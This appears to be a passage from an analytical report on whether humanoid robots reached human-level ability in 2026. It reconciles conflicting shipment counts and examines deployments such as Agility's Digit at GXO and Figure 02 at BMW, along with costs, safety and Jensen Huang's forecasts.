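The first three counts come from research firms. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (TechRepublic) reports the lowest, Counterpoint Research (2026) published its own, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's figures. The other two counts come from Chinese industry bodies. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports the alliance's figure, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the committee's.

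The three research firms' estimates are fairly close. Their growth rates all imply that roughly 5,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2025. For 2026, the lower two totals differ by 2,900 robots. Smart Analytics Global credits AgiBot with 8,400 robots and Unitree with 5,900, while Counterpoint credits them with 9,700 and more than 7,000. These two companies account for about 2,400 of the difference, so the firms probably disagree about which of their models or deliveries to include.

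IDC's figure for China's share of humanoid robot shipments is 95% in Koetsier's account and 77.9%, or just over 19,000 robots, in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). The higher figure probably covers robots from Chinese makers, and the lower one robots that went to buyers in China. Smart Analytics Global similarly reports that Chinese makers supplied over 97% of the robots and Chinese customers bought over 85%.

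The committee's figure of 40,000 is much harder to reconcile. If that is 97% of the world total, makers worldwide shipped about 41,000 humanoids, nearly twice Counterpoint's count. According to 廖, the committee did not disclose its counting method, so the cause of the gap can only be inferred.

Even if the committee counted factory output instead of deliveries, that probably explains little of the difference, because the two largest makers appear to have shipped nearly all the humanoids they built. Unitree shipped 96% of what it built in 2025. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its 5,168 shipments in 2025 and Counterpoint's figures for the first three quarters of 2026 add up to about 19,500.

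A broader definition is more plausible, but it would have to be very broad, because Counterpoint already includes small humanoids such as Unitree's G1 and AgiBot's X series. It evidently includes wheeled ones too, since Galbot, which makes two-armed robots on wheels, ranks third in its list. The committee might also have counted toys, simple educational kits or robots that makers kept for their own use.

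The research firms may also have missed small makers. Counterpoint's top five companies shipped about 19,000 robots, which leaves roughly 3,000 in its count for all the others. To reach the committee's total, the others would have had to ship about 21,000. That is conceivable, because Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* puts the number of humanoid companies at more than 300, and 21,000 would be about 70 each. But Counterpoint would have had to miss six of every seven robots from the smaller companies.

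The research firms' range of 19,000 to 25,000 is safer to use because they publish figures for individual makers that others can check. AgiBot cites Counterpoint's figure of 9,700 for its own half-year shipments. It also has a reason to prefer Counterpoint's world total, which gives it a 43% market share, while the committee's total would give it about 24%.

### The 2025 baseline

The counts for 2025 range even more widely, from the IFR's figure of about 7,000 to LinkerBot's 20,000. The IFR's narrow definition explains most of the difference. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) covers only full-size humanoids, taller than 140 centimetres, that makers intend for professional use other than research and entertainment. It includes humanoids on wheels but excludes consumer and military robots. This definition leaves out much of the market, because small humanoids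 are the most popular type for both entertainment and research.

The IFR's criteria don't fit its own description of the market very well. To qualify, a robot must operate autonomously in places designed for people, yet the IFR says that most current uses are specialized and often need teleoperation. Bieller's remark about research institutions also suggests that many of the 7,000 went to the kind of buyer the definition is meant to exclude, which can happen when a maker intends a robot for a factory but sells it to a laboratory.

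Between the two extremes, the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipments in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and Counterpoint counted 16,000. A Chinese report from March 2026 attributed 14,400 robots, or 84.7% of the world total, to China, which implies about 17,000 worldwide. That report didn't disclose its method either, so comparing its total with the committee's 40,000 would not give a meaningful growth rate.

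Early counts can also be wrong about individual companies. In January, CGTN (2026) put Unitree's 2025 shipments at 4,200, about a quarter below the figure later given in Unitree's prospectus. The totals for the third quarter of 2026 are days old and may change too.

Growth is best measured with one firm's numbers. According to Counterpoint, makers shipped about 5,500 humanoids in the first half of 2025, 10,500 in the second half and 22,000 in the first half of 2026, so shipments roughly doubled every six months. In the third quarter of 2026 they reached 16,000, about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half.

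Humanoids are still a small part of robotics. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. That is nearly 40 for every humanoid Counterpoint counted.

### The largest makers

AgiBot and Unitree supplied about three-quarters of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, but their share fell to 55% in the third quarter as UBTECH caught up. The table's 2025 figures come from company reports compiled by Aichi Prefecture (2026), and the rest come from Counterpoint. The third-quarter figures are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying each maker's market share by the total of 16,000.

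| Maker | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | 9,700 | 4,600 |
| Unitree | About 5,500 | Over 7,000 | 4,200 |
| UBTECH | 1,079 | About 970 | 3,200 |
| Galbot | — | Over 1,100 | 800 |

UBTECH shipped about three times as many robots in the third quarter as in the previous six months. It accounted for over half of the industry's third-quarter growth over the average quarter in the first half. UBTECH is best known for the Walker S, a factory humanoid, but Infox.ru attributes the rise in sales to a new series of lifelike robots designed to interact with visitors.

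American makers barely appear in these figures. Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025, according to CGTN. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Tesla had not publicly disclosed any production Optimus from its new line by its second-quarter results call. Some counts would exclude Tesla's robots anyway, because the company has been testing them in its own car factories. Morgan Stanley's forecasts, for example, exclude prototypes, trials and internal use, according to a page from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

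A maker's sales are a poor measure of how capable its robots are. Boston Dynamics is not in Counterpoint's top five for either period, although the new hand on its Atlas robot is among the most advanced of the year.

The counts also include very different machines. UBTECH earned about 820 million yuan from full-size humanoids and related services in 2025, or roughly $114,000 for each robot sold. AgiBot's total revenue of 1.05 billion yuan comes to about $30,000 per robot. A thousand small humanoids for stage shows count the same as a thousand factory machines, though the factory machines would be much stronger evidence for Huang's forecast if they worked.

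### What the buyers wanted

Counterpoint divides the shipments for the first half of 2026 by use. The numbers of robots below are its percentages applied to 22,000.

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance, plus data production and research | Over 60% | Over 13,200 |
| Service and guidance | About 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
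| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Research and teaching are Unitree's strongest market. Its G1 is small and has well-developed programming tools, so universities can use it to test new walking or grasping software. A robot that can't yet do a job may suit these buyers, because their research is on getting it to do one.

Companies also buy humanoids to collect training data. Several data production and training centres use the Kuavo, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Leju Robotics, and UBTECH has orders from such centres too. People there teleoperate the robots to record the data. These sales count towards the growth in shipments, but the demand exists because robots still need much more training.

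Many entertainment customers rent humanoids. AgiBot's X2 is popular with Chinese companies that hire out robots for events, where they can make money from a humanoid that performs a few rehearsed routines. Shipment counts include every robot these companies buy, even if it spends much of the year in storage.

Service work grew fastest in the third quarter. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint found parks, shops and other public places provided most of the growth. The Chinese theme-park company Chimelong could have nearly 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of the year. A photograph in Global Times shows one demonstrating a tea ceremony at a Chimelong park, though the caption does not indicate whether a person was controlling it. People are paid to greet visitors and pose for pictures, but this work rarely requires skilled hands.

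Galbot and the Chinese delivery company Meituan have moved their joint pharmacy project from a pilot to regular operation, according to Infox.ru, so its robots count as deployed. A pharmacy robot has to find the right product and pick it up, and a mistake could harm a customer. The setting makes the task easier, since the boxes are presumably light and sit in known positions on fixed shelves. Neither Infox.ru nor Counterpoint reports how many orders a robot fills in a shift, how many are wrong or how often a person intervenes. Counterpoint also describes unstaffed pharmacies and similar shops as important places to gather training data, so the robots may be there to collect data as well as to sell medicine.

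Manufacturing and logistics together took 18% of shipments, and most of the projects were still pilots in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint's Ethan Qi. The two sectors' share rose in the first half while total shipments roughly quadrupled, so shipments to factories and warehouses must have more than quadrupled.

TechNode (2026) reports Smart Analytics Global's finding that "industrial and commercial applications" made up more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. This seems to conflict with Counterpoint's figures, in which service, manufacturing and logistics add up to only 37%. The most likely explanation is that Smart Analytics Global counts a robot hired for a shopping-centre show as commercial. That is a fair use of the word, but readers could easily take the 70% to mean that most humanoids now work in industry.

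IDC (2026) reported in April that more than 85% of humanoids were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. It said these uses were mainly for demonstration, interaction and testing the technology. Counterpoint's two closest categories add up to at least 79%, so the firms broadly agree.

### Homes

Very few humanoids seem to have gone to private homes in 2026. Counterpoint doesn't list home use as a category, and the uses it does list account for at least 97% of shipments. Unless it counts home robots under another category, such as entertainment, households received at most about 660 of the 22,000 robots shipped in the first half of the year.

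The best-known home model is 1X's NEO, which costs $20,000. 1X was not in the top five of Counterpoint's ranking for the first half of the year, where Leju placed fifth with 650 robots, so it can't have delivered many by the summer. It was also outside the top five in the third quarter, when the threshold was about 800.

NEO's sales are also poor evidence for reading D, because the robot relies on remote operators for most tasks. This makes it expensive to serve many homes, since an operator can steer only one robot at a time.

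UBTECH has started a home brand called UWORLD, which focuses on companionship, education and entertainment. Those uses avoid most of the difficult handling that housework involves, so a company could sell many robots that talk to children or keep older people company without making their hands dexterous enough for housework.

The IFR's 2025 tally excludes consumer humanoids. In a May press release, the IFR said mass adoption of humanoids in private households would not happen in the near or medium term.

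### What sales growth shows about ability

The growth in shipments shows some progress. Makers can now build thousands of humanoids consistently enough to sell them, which was not certain a few years ago. Unitree's net profit for the first nine months of 2026 was 387 million yuan, more than three times that of a year earlier, so its sales do more than generate publicity. Cheaper robots also help research, because a laboratory that can afford ten G1s can run ten experiments at once. The recordings from data centres may also improve the next generation of software.

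But shipments can rise for reasons that have little to do with the robots' ability. Prices may fall, or a government may support the industry. Fortune describes state support for China's humanoid startups as massive. *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026) reports that UBTECH's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said in January that manufacturers were ordering its robots for fear of falling behind their rivals, even though the Walker S2 was only 30–50% as productive as a person at a few tasks. A manufacturer might sensibly buy a few slow robots now to learn how to use better ones later.

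The uses that grew most also depend on things robots could already do fairly well. A robot performer needs to walk and dance without falling, and a robot guide needs to talk and find its way around a familiar building. Sales of these robots fit the evidence that movement has advanced faster than dexterity, but they can't show that either has reached human level.

Sales also lag behind new abilities, because a factory usually tries a few robots before it orders hundreds, and the maker then has to build them. If humanoids had reached human level at factory work in the autumn of 2026, the effect on shipments would probably not be visible until well into 2027. Low industrial sales this year are therefore only weak evidence against Huang's forecast. Repeat orders from factories that had finished their trials would be much better evidence than total shipments, because those customers would already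 know how the robots performed over a full shift.

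## Humanoids at work in factories and warehouses

A repeat order of that kind came in October. GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other companies, announced that it would use a humanoid called Digit at two more American sites, as Peachey reported in *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses* (2026). Customers like GXO can best judge whether a robot meets reading C, which requires a humanoid to match an average worker on a defined job for a full shift, without remote help. Several robots have met part of that standard, but no customer appears to have published figures showing that one has met all of it.

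### Agility's revenue

Agility Robotics of Oregon, which makes Digit, has one of the longest records of putting humanoids to paid work. Digit walks on two legs and carries totes, the plastic boxes warehouses use to move goods. *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) describes its legs as birdlike and its hands as more like grippers or claws. Carrying totes therefore tests walking, lifting and reliability, but hardly any dexterity.

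Agility joined the Nasdaq stock market on 5 November by merging with a listed investment company. *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the deal raised about $465 million. The merger required the companies to file detailed accounts with the US regulator on a form called an S-4. Figure, Apptronik and 1X are private and haven't had to do this, so Agility's accounts give an unusually clear view of what customers pay for.

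Humanoids working in factories and warehouses have brought in very little revenue so far. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362. That was 72% less than a year earlier, mainly because the company sold about $500,000 worth of robots in early 2025 and none in 2026. 钛媒体's *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”* adds that about 70% of the half-year revenue came from related parties, meaning investors in Agility or others with close ties to it, so other customers paid only about $52,000.

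Agility plans to rent out its next model, Digit 5, for $8,500 a month. At that price, $174,362 would rent one robot for 20.5 months, or three to four robots for the half-year. More Digits may have been working, because Agility may charge less for the current Digit 4 or for a pilot, and a robot it has sold outright earns no rent. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's analysis of the filing, found that one unnamed investor ordered five robots for $1.05 million in total. That order supplied more than half of Agility's 2025 revenue of $1.78 million.

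If Digit could already do a worker's job for a full shift, more companies would probably be paying for it after two years of commercial use. Low revenue doesn't prove that the robot works badly, though, since a young company may give its first customers generous terms.

### How many Digits are at work

Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, writes that Agility has deployed Digit at nine customer sites. But according to 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026), Agility claims in its filing only that Digit 4 is in use, or about to be, at nine sites. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* (2026) similarly refers to "deployment commitments". Some of the nine sites may therefore not have had a working robot yet.

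Nexithon Technologies compared the numbers for each customer, and 钛媒体 describes the Amazon trial.

| Customer | Number of Digits | Customer's own account |
|---|---|---|
| GXO, Flowery Branch, Georgia | 3, according to Agility | More than 100,000 totes moved |
| Schaeffler, US factories | 8, according to Agility | 3 at work, in December 2025 and again in July 2026 |
| Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada | 7 under contract, 3 of them being installed in April | Rental agreement signed after a pilot |
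| Mercado Libre | Not published | Deal announced, "excited to test" |
| Amazon, near Seattle | 2, in a 2023 trial | Testing announced in 2023 |

Agility's count for Schaeffler may include robots the customer has ordered but not yet put to work. Amazon, also an investor in Agility, had dropped off the list of active commercial customers by June 2026, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026). Agility responded that it had completed several pilots with Amazon and hoped to continue once Digit 5 was available.

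### The 100,000 totes in Georgia

Flowery Branch is the best-documented of these sites. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes how wheeled robots bring totes to Digit, which lifts them onto a conveyor, while Agility's software coordinates the handovers. GXO piloted Digit there in late 2023 and signed a multi-year rental agreement in June 2024. By November 2025 Digit had moved 100,000 totes, a figure GXO has repeated, so it counts as deployed there.

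Neither company has published how many hours the work took or how many totes a robot moves per hour. 钛媒体 divides 100,000 totes by the roughly 510 days between the agreement and the milestone, which gives 196 a day. An experienced worker handles dozens of boxes an hour and hundreds in a shift, so all the robots at the site together averaged about as much per day as one person does in a shift, perhaps less. The average includes weekends and days when the robots were switched off, so it doesn't measure how fast Digit works.

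A second, very rough estimate uses operating hours. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours for Digit across its nine sites. If Flowery Branch accounts for a ninth of them, about 7,200, its robots moved around 14 totes an hour. Flowery Branch is the oldest commercial site and probably accounts for more than a ninth of the hours, which would make the true rate lower. But the hours run to May 2026 and the tote count only to November 2025, and Digit may have spent part of its time waiting for totes, both of which would make the true rate higher.

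Agility says Digit is about 98% accurate while on task at GXO. At 196 totes a day, that would be about four errors, which matters little unless each one stops the conveyor. Nexithon Technologies found no published figures for uptime or for the share of tasks that need a person.

FreightWaves' *North America becomes GXO’s fastest-growing market in Q2, topping $782M* reports that GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, described the company as still testing humanoids after 45 pilots. He said that GXO had not yet made a return on them and probably would not for a couple of years. 钛媒体 reports that, by GXO's count, no humanoids went into production in 2026. That seems to contradict the Georgia deployment, but GXO may have been counting only robots that started regular work this year.

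Kelleher is more enthusiastic about what the machines can do. He told Brady (2026), in *GXO CEO*, that GXO was running pilots with five humanoid makers. Brady writes that some of the humanoids in GXO's operations can now unload a truck and sort lipstick. Sorting lipstick would be a much better test of dexterity than lifting totes, though the article gives no speed or success rate. Kelleher cares more about better hands than about running and jumping, which is understandable because hands have lagged far behind legs.

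GXO will expand its use of Digit to North Carolina and Tennessee in early 2027, starting with Digit 4 and later moving to Digit 5, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). GXO has used Digit for more than two years and would be unlikely to order more if it were useless. But it is ordering before it has made a return, so it may be paying mainly to learn, which is how 钛媒体 interprets the decision. The order is good evidence that GXO expects Digit to improve, but much weaker evidence that Digit already performs like a human worker.

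### The $300 million order

Agility also advertises more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, but most of what is known about them makes them poor evidence about the robot. The whole sum comes from one unnamed customer, a related party, which has signed a three-year rental contract for 1,000 robots. For each robot it takes, the customer receives 453 warrants, which are rights to buy Agility shares. According to GeekWire, Agility acknowledges in the small print of its June presentation that the figure "is not a measure of current period revenue".

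The order is also conditional. According to 钛媒体, the customer takes the robots in batches, and Digit has to be able to do a particular job before the next batch is released. The two companies have to agree on a throughput target for each job. This is a sensible way to buy a humanoid and close to what reading C requires, so the targets and results would be very informative if Agility published them. There are no results yet. Agility has built about ten Digit 5s and plans to supply early customers in the first half of 2027, with general sales from the end of that year.

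### The best results: Apollo, the G2 and Figure 02

Apollo, a humanoid made by the Texas company Apptronik, has the highest published speed relative to a person. It reached 96% of the human baseline in warehouse tests such as kitting (gathering the items for a set or an order), according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). Apptronik and GXO have tried the robot on more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's own test site.

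If Apollo could keep up that pace for eight hours by itself, it would nearly meet reading C for kitting. But 商傳媒 doesn't report how long the tests lasted, who the human baseline was or how often engineers helped. GXO evidently wants more evidence too, since its November letter of intent covers up to 1,000 Apollos over four years only if they meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that trials in working warehouses will begin in 2027, with the first deployment late that year.

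The strongest full-shift result comes from China. Nexithon Technologies reports that a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial, and that it cut the cycle time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. Nexithon names the maker as PIABOT, probably a mistake for AgiBot, whose wheeled humanoid is also called the G2.

The robot finished a task every 12.6 seconds on average for a whole working day. Because it made no errors in 2,283 attempts, we can be 95% confident that the underlying error rate in those conditions was below about 0.13%, or roughly one in 760. Few of the year's published tests of robot hands and arms included enough attempts to support such a claim. The trial is also evidence against the common criticism that humanoids only perform well in two-minute videos.

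Nexithon Technologies doesn't say whether the original 18 seconds was a worker's time or an earlier robot's. If it was a worker's, the G2 was about 40% faster than a person. Nexithon also doesn't report whether anyone adjusted or restarted the robot during the eight hours, or whether the factory's owner checked the count. If a worker used to do the job in 18 seconds and the robot had no help, the G2 has probably met reading C for one short, repetitive task. That would be a narrow success, because conventional robot arms have long done many jobs of that kind.

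Figure, a Californian company, ran the best-known trial in a Western car factory and described it in a November 2025 report. Over 11 months, its Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and placed them in a fixture for welding. BMW has confirmed that it tested the robot there. Figure says the robots worked ten-hour weekday shifts and loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, for more than 30,000 cars.

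That averages about 72 parts an hour, and three parts per car. If each 84-second cycle covered the three parts for one car, a robot that never stopped would have loaded about 129 parts an hour, and Figure 02 averaged about 56% of that rate. The production line may have caused some of the lost time. Figure's targets included more than 99% accurate placement and no interventions in a shift, but it didn't publish how many interventions took place. The trial shows that a humanoid can do useful work on a production line for months, but it came before Huang's forecast, so it can't count as progress during 2026.

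### Tesla, Hyundai and UBTECH

Tesla tests Optimus in its own plants, so no outside buyer can confirm the results. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, acknowledged on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that the robots at the Fremont factory in California were there mainly to learn and not to do productive work, according to gabbyssandbox, in *A Deep Dive Into Agility Robotics*. The new production line had not changed that by the second-quarter call. On that evidence, Optimus is not close to meeting reading C.

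Hyundai is in a similar position with Atlas, because it owns the robot's maker, Boston Dynamics. The American television programme *60 Minutes* filmed Atlas sorting roof racks in a trial at Hyundai's car plant in Georgia. Hyundai does not appear to have published how many parts Atlas handles in a shift or how that compares with its workers. Hyundai said at CES in January that it planned to start using the robot for regular work in 2028.

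The best figure for UBTECH's robot is still the January estimate from the company's chief brand officer, which was 30–50% of a person's productivity at a few tasks. The true figure at the time was probably no higher, since a company executive has no reason to understate the robot's productivity. UBTECH may well have improved the robot since, but it would have had to at least double the robot's productivity to match a person's.

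Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, made a broader version of the same point in August. He said factories have not widely adopted robots because the robots generalize poorly and are less efficient than people. A factory can use a slow robot that does many jobs or a fast one that does only one, but it has little use for a robot that is both slow and inflexible. Unitree's own sales fit this account. 钛媒体 reports that industrial uses supplied only 9% of the company's humanoid revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, while research and education supplied 74%.

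Some estimates of factory demand are much higher. Helen Fang of the bank HSBC, cited by Nexithon Technologies, attributes about half of Chinese demand for humanoids in 2026 to factories, whereas Counterpoint Research attributes 13% of world shipments to them. Fang based her estimate on visits to suppliers, so she may be counting planned orders and robots that factories buy for trials. China's government wants the country to be able to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand by the end of 2026, which gives state-owned factories in particular a reason to buy them early.

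The table sets the main cases against the requirements of reading C.

| Robot and site | Paid job or trial | Full shift | Pace compared with a person | Count of human help | Confirmed by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit at GXO | Paid job | Not published | Not published, probably well below | Not published | Total number of totes |
| G2, seat-belt component | Trial | Yes, eight hours | Possibly faster | Not published | Not reported |
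| Figure 02 at BMW | Trial on a production line | Yes, ten hours | 56% of the job's full rate | Not published | That the test took place |
| Apollo | Tests | Not reported | 96% | Not published | Not reported |
| Walker S2 | A few factory tasks | Not reported | 30–50% | Not published | Not reported |
| Optimus at Tesla | Mainly learning | Not published | Not published | Not published | Tesla is its own customer |

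The column for human help is the emptiest, although it matters most, and only the companies running the robots could fill it in.

### Batteries and breakdowns

A short demonstration can leave out charging. Digit 4 runs for about four hours and then needs about two to charge, according to 钛媒体. In an eight-hour shift that starts with a full battery, it would work for six hours. Keeping one workstation going around the clock would take one and a half robots on average.

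Digit 5 will run for only 90 minutes, but Agility promises it will charge in nine. In an eight-hour shift it would stop four times and lose 36 minutes, no more than a worker loses to breaks. It could work almost 22 hours a day. Other makers swap the battery instead, and UBTECH says its Walker S2 can do this by itself in about three minutes. If these designs work as promised, battery life will no longer be a good reason to doubt that humanoids can work a full shift.

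In practice, robots seem to stand idle for other reasons. 钛媒体 estimates that each Digit works between 720 and 2,400 hours a year, or 8% to 27% of the year. The range is wide because the estimate assumes three to five robots per site, running for one to two years. Most of the range is below the roughly 2,080 hours a year that a full-time American worker is paid for. A robot may be idle because it has broken down, the site runs only one shift, or there are no more totes to move.

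Breakdowns are harder to measure, because companies rarely disclose them. Figure reported that the forearm failed most often at BMW, which is unsurprising given how many motors and wires it holds. Agility expects to spend about $15,000 a year on software and maintenance for each Digit, a tenth of what the robot costs to build.

Agility also assumes that each robot will last five years, but its accounts give some reason to doubt this. In 2025 it wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment, which is mostly robots at customers' sites. Sankar suspects that the company was retiring older robots early. Agility may have retired them more because it was about to launch a better model than because they were worn out. If a robot lasts three years instead of five, Agility's average cost for building, installing and maintaining it rises from $48,000 a year to $70,000.

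### Robots that fall when the power is cut

The usual way to make an industrial robot safe in an emergency is to cut the power to its motors. Brakes then hold a fixed arm in place, and a wheeled robot stops. A two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance, so without power it falls, possibly onto the person the emergency stop was supposed to protect. Engineers can design it to crouch or sit down before it switches off, but that takes time and requires the motors, sensors and software to keep working during the emergency.

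Existing rules for industrial robots don't fully address this problem. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright. It was at the working-draft stage in 2025, and ISO standards usually take about three years, so the final version was probably still some way off in 2026. Without a final standard, each maker has to make its own case to customers and inspectors that its robot is safe.

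Digit has made some progress on safety. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* describes it as the first humanoid to pass a safety audit at a working site by a laboratory that the US workplace safety regulator recognises. Passing an audit of one installation doesn't give the robot general permission to walk among workers.

Safety concerns have already held back at least one customer. In Amazon's trial, Digit could do its task, but only in an area separated from employees. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst recalled that when the companies discussed using more robots, Amazon said that certifying its own wheeled robots had taken three or four years and asked how a robot that has to balance could be certified. Safety certification may have been as big an obstacle as Digit's speed.

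A fence also limits which jobs a humanoid can do. At Flowery Branch, wheeled robots and a conveyor carry the totes to and from Digit, so people can stay away. Many other jobs involve working next to colleagues or walking through shared aisles, and the main argument for a human shape is that the robot can take a person's place without the site being rebuilt. Agility designed Digit 5 to work close to people without barriers, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes, batteries et améliorations* (2026). The extra sensors and safety computers make it larger and heavier, and raise the cost of its parts from about $125,000 to $150,000. Customers won't be able to test Digit 5 without barriers at scale until 2027.

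### The cost of a completed task

Agility's rental price makes it possible to compare Digit's cost with a person's. The cost per task is the hourly cost divided by the number of tasks done in an hour. Because the rent is fixed, Digit costs less per hour the more hours it works. Sankar estimates that an American warehouse worker costs an employer $24 to $28 an hour, including taxes, benefits or agency fees. The table uses $26 and shows how fast Digit would have to work to cost the same per task.

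| Use of the robot | Digit's cost per hour | Pace needed to match a person's cost |
|---|---|---|
| One eight-hour shift, five days a week | $49 | 189% of a person's |
| Two shifts, five days a week | $25 | 94% |
| 20 hours a day, every day | $14 | 54% |

These figures exclude a one-off installation fee of $25,000, which adds about 8% if the customer spreads it over a three-year contract. They also exclude the wages of anyone who helps the robot. With one supervisor for every ten robots, for example, the pace needed in the last row rises from 54% to 64%.

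On a single shift, then, Digit would lose money even if it were as good as a worker. A robot that worked 20 hours a day at a little over half a person's pace could pay for itself without meeting reading C. Agility, which uses the most favourable assumptions, compared the rent at its investor day with a labour cost of about $30.50 an hour, and 钛媒体 calculates that at 20 hours a day the robot would cost 46% as much per hour as a worker. But Digit does not yet do as much useful work in an hour as a person. If it works at between a fifteenth and a fifth of a person's pace, as 钛媒体 assumes, each task costs roughly two to seven times as much as it would with a human worker.

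If a person moves 50 totes an hour, the rough estimate of 14 an hour at Flowery Branch is 28% of human speed, a little above that range. At Digit 5's rental price, each tote would cost about $3.50 if the robot worked one shift a day, or $1 if it worked 20 hours, compared with 52 cents for the person. Apollo's 96% of human speed would be enough to break even on two shifts if Apptronik charged the same rent as Agility and the robot kept up that pace outside its tests.

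Comparable costs for conventional machines are harder to find, but customers' choices give some idea of their value. GXO expected to deploy around 20,000 robots of all kinds in 2026, according to FreightWaves, while Agility lists three Digits at GXO. GXO evidently already finds other machines worth buying in large numbers. A conveyor or sorting machine does only one job but can run for most of the day, and 钛媒体 estimates that dedicated sorting equipment can be in use more than 80% of the time.

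A humanoid makes most sense where no single job would keep a dedicated machine busy. It could move totes in the morning, unload pallets in the afternoon and inspect goods at night, and Agility lists several such jobs for Digit 5. This requires generalization as well as speed, because a robot that needs weeks of preparation for each new job can't switch between them in a day. At the sites with published results, each humanoid has mostly done one job, so it has to compete directly with cheaper machines.

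## How Huang's forecast compares with other forecasts

Ten months before CES, Huang made a more cautious forecast about humanoids, and it has held up much better than his CES forecast of "this year". He has since given other timelines, nearly all of them longer. Rival executives, critics and the Chinese government also made predictions for 2026 or later, and a few were precise enough to check.

### Huang's other timelines

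In March 2025, after a keynote in San Jose, journalists asked Huang what would show that AI had become ubiquitous. He said one sign might be humanoid robots "wandering around", which he expected in less than five years. Nellis reports that he expected factories to adopt them first, because the setting is controlled, the jobs are specific and the value is easy to calculate. Huang put the going rent at about $100,000, presumably per year, and Agility's price for Digit 5 comes to $102,000 a year. His forecast of robots wandering around runs until March 2030, and little that happened in 2026 counts against it.

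That August, Huang told analysts on an earnings call that physical AI had "arrived". Liu points out that the humanoid industry's total disclosed revenue was under $1 billion at the time.

On 19 March 2026, ten weeks after his January forecast, Huang was a guest on All-In Podcast's *Jensen Huang LIVE* (2026). Co-host Jason Calacanis asked how far away "robot chefs" or "robot butlers" were, and Huang answered about three to five years, which means 2029 to 2031. The wording comes from an AI-assisted translation in Wallstreetcn's *In addition to the important GTC conference speech* (2026), so it may not be exact. According to the article's summary, he predicted that robots would be ubiquitous by then, which is a stronger claim than his answer to Calacanis. That answer seems to have been about when capable robots would become reasonable products.

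Over the summer Huang talked more about the money in robotics than about what robots could do. On an earnings call in May he expected rapid growth in robotics over the next five years, according to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026). In June he said humanoids would open a "multitrillion-dollar economic opportunity", GamesBeat's *Nvidia and Unitree release H2 Plus reference design for humanoid robots* reports. 量子位's *黄仁勋：不玩𝕏是我太内向，现在为AI必须站出来* (2026) summarises an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator in which he expected robots to support Nvidia's next $100 billion market.

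According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, one of Huang's July remarks did concern ability. He argued that if software can generate video of someone lifting a glass, it should be able to make a robot lift one. Brooks's objection that video doesn't capture touch applies here too.

By October Nvidia's wording had become more cautious. The January press release quoted Huang as saying that the ChatGPT moment for robotics "is here". In the announcement for the Berlin conference on 21 October, he said it "is fast approaching" (Rojas, 2026, *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*). Quotations in press releases are usually marketing copy, so Nvidia may not have thought much about either line. But it probably wouldn't have moved the milestone back into the future if it believed its January forecast was coming true.

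### Whether the timelines conflict

The easiest way to reconcile these statements is to separate ability from wide use. A laboratory robot could match people in 2026 but might take several more years to become safe, cheap and available in large numbers. The March 2025 forecast, about robots wandering around in factories and elsewhere, fits this distinction well.

Huang's March 2026 answer is harder to reconcile with his forecast. A humanoid that matched people across ordinary physical tasks (reading D) could already cook dinner, so the three to five years would have to be for turning it into a product. That is possible, since new machines often take that long. But someone who heard only the March answer would not have guessed that Huang expected human-level robots by December.

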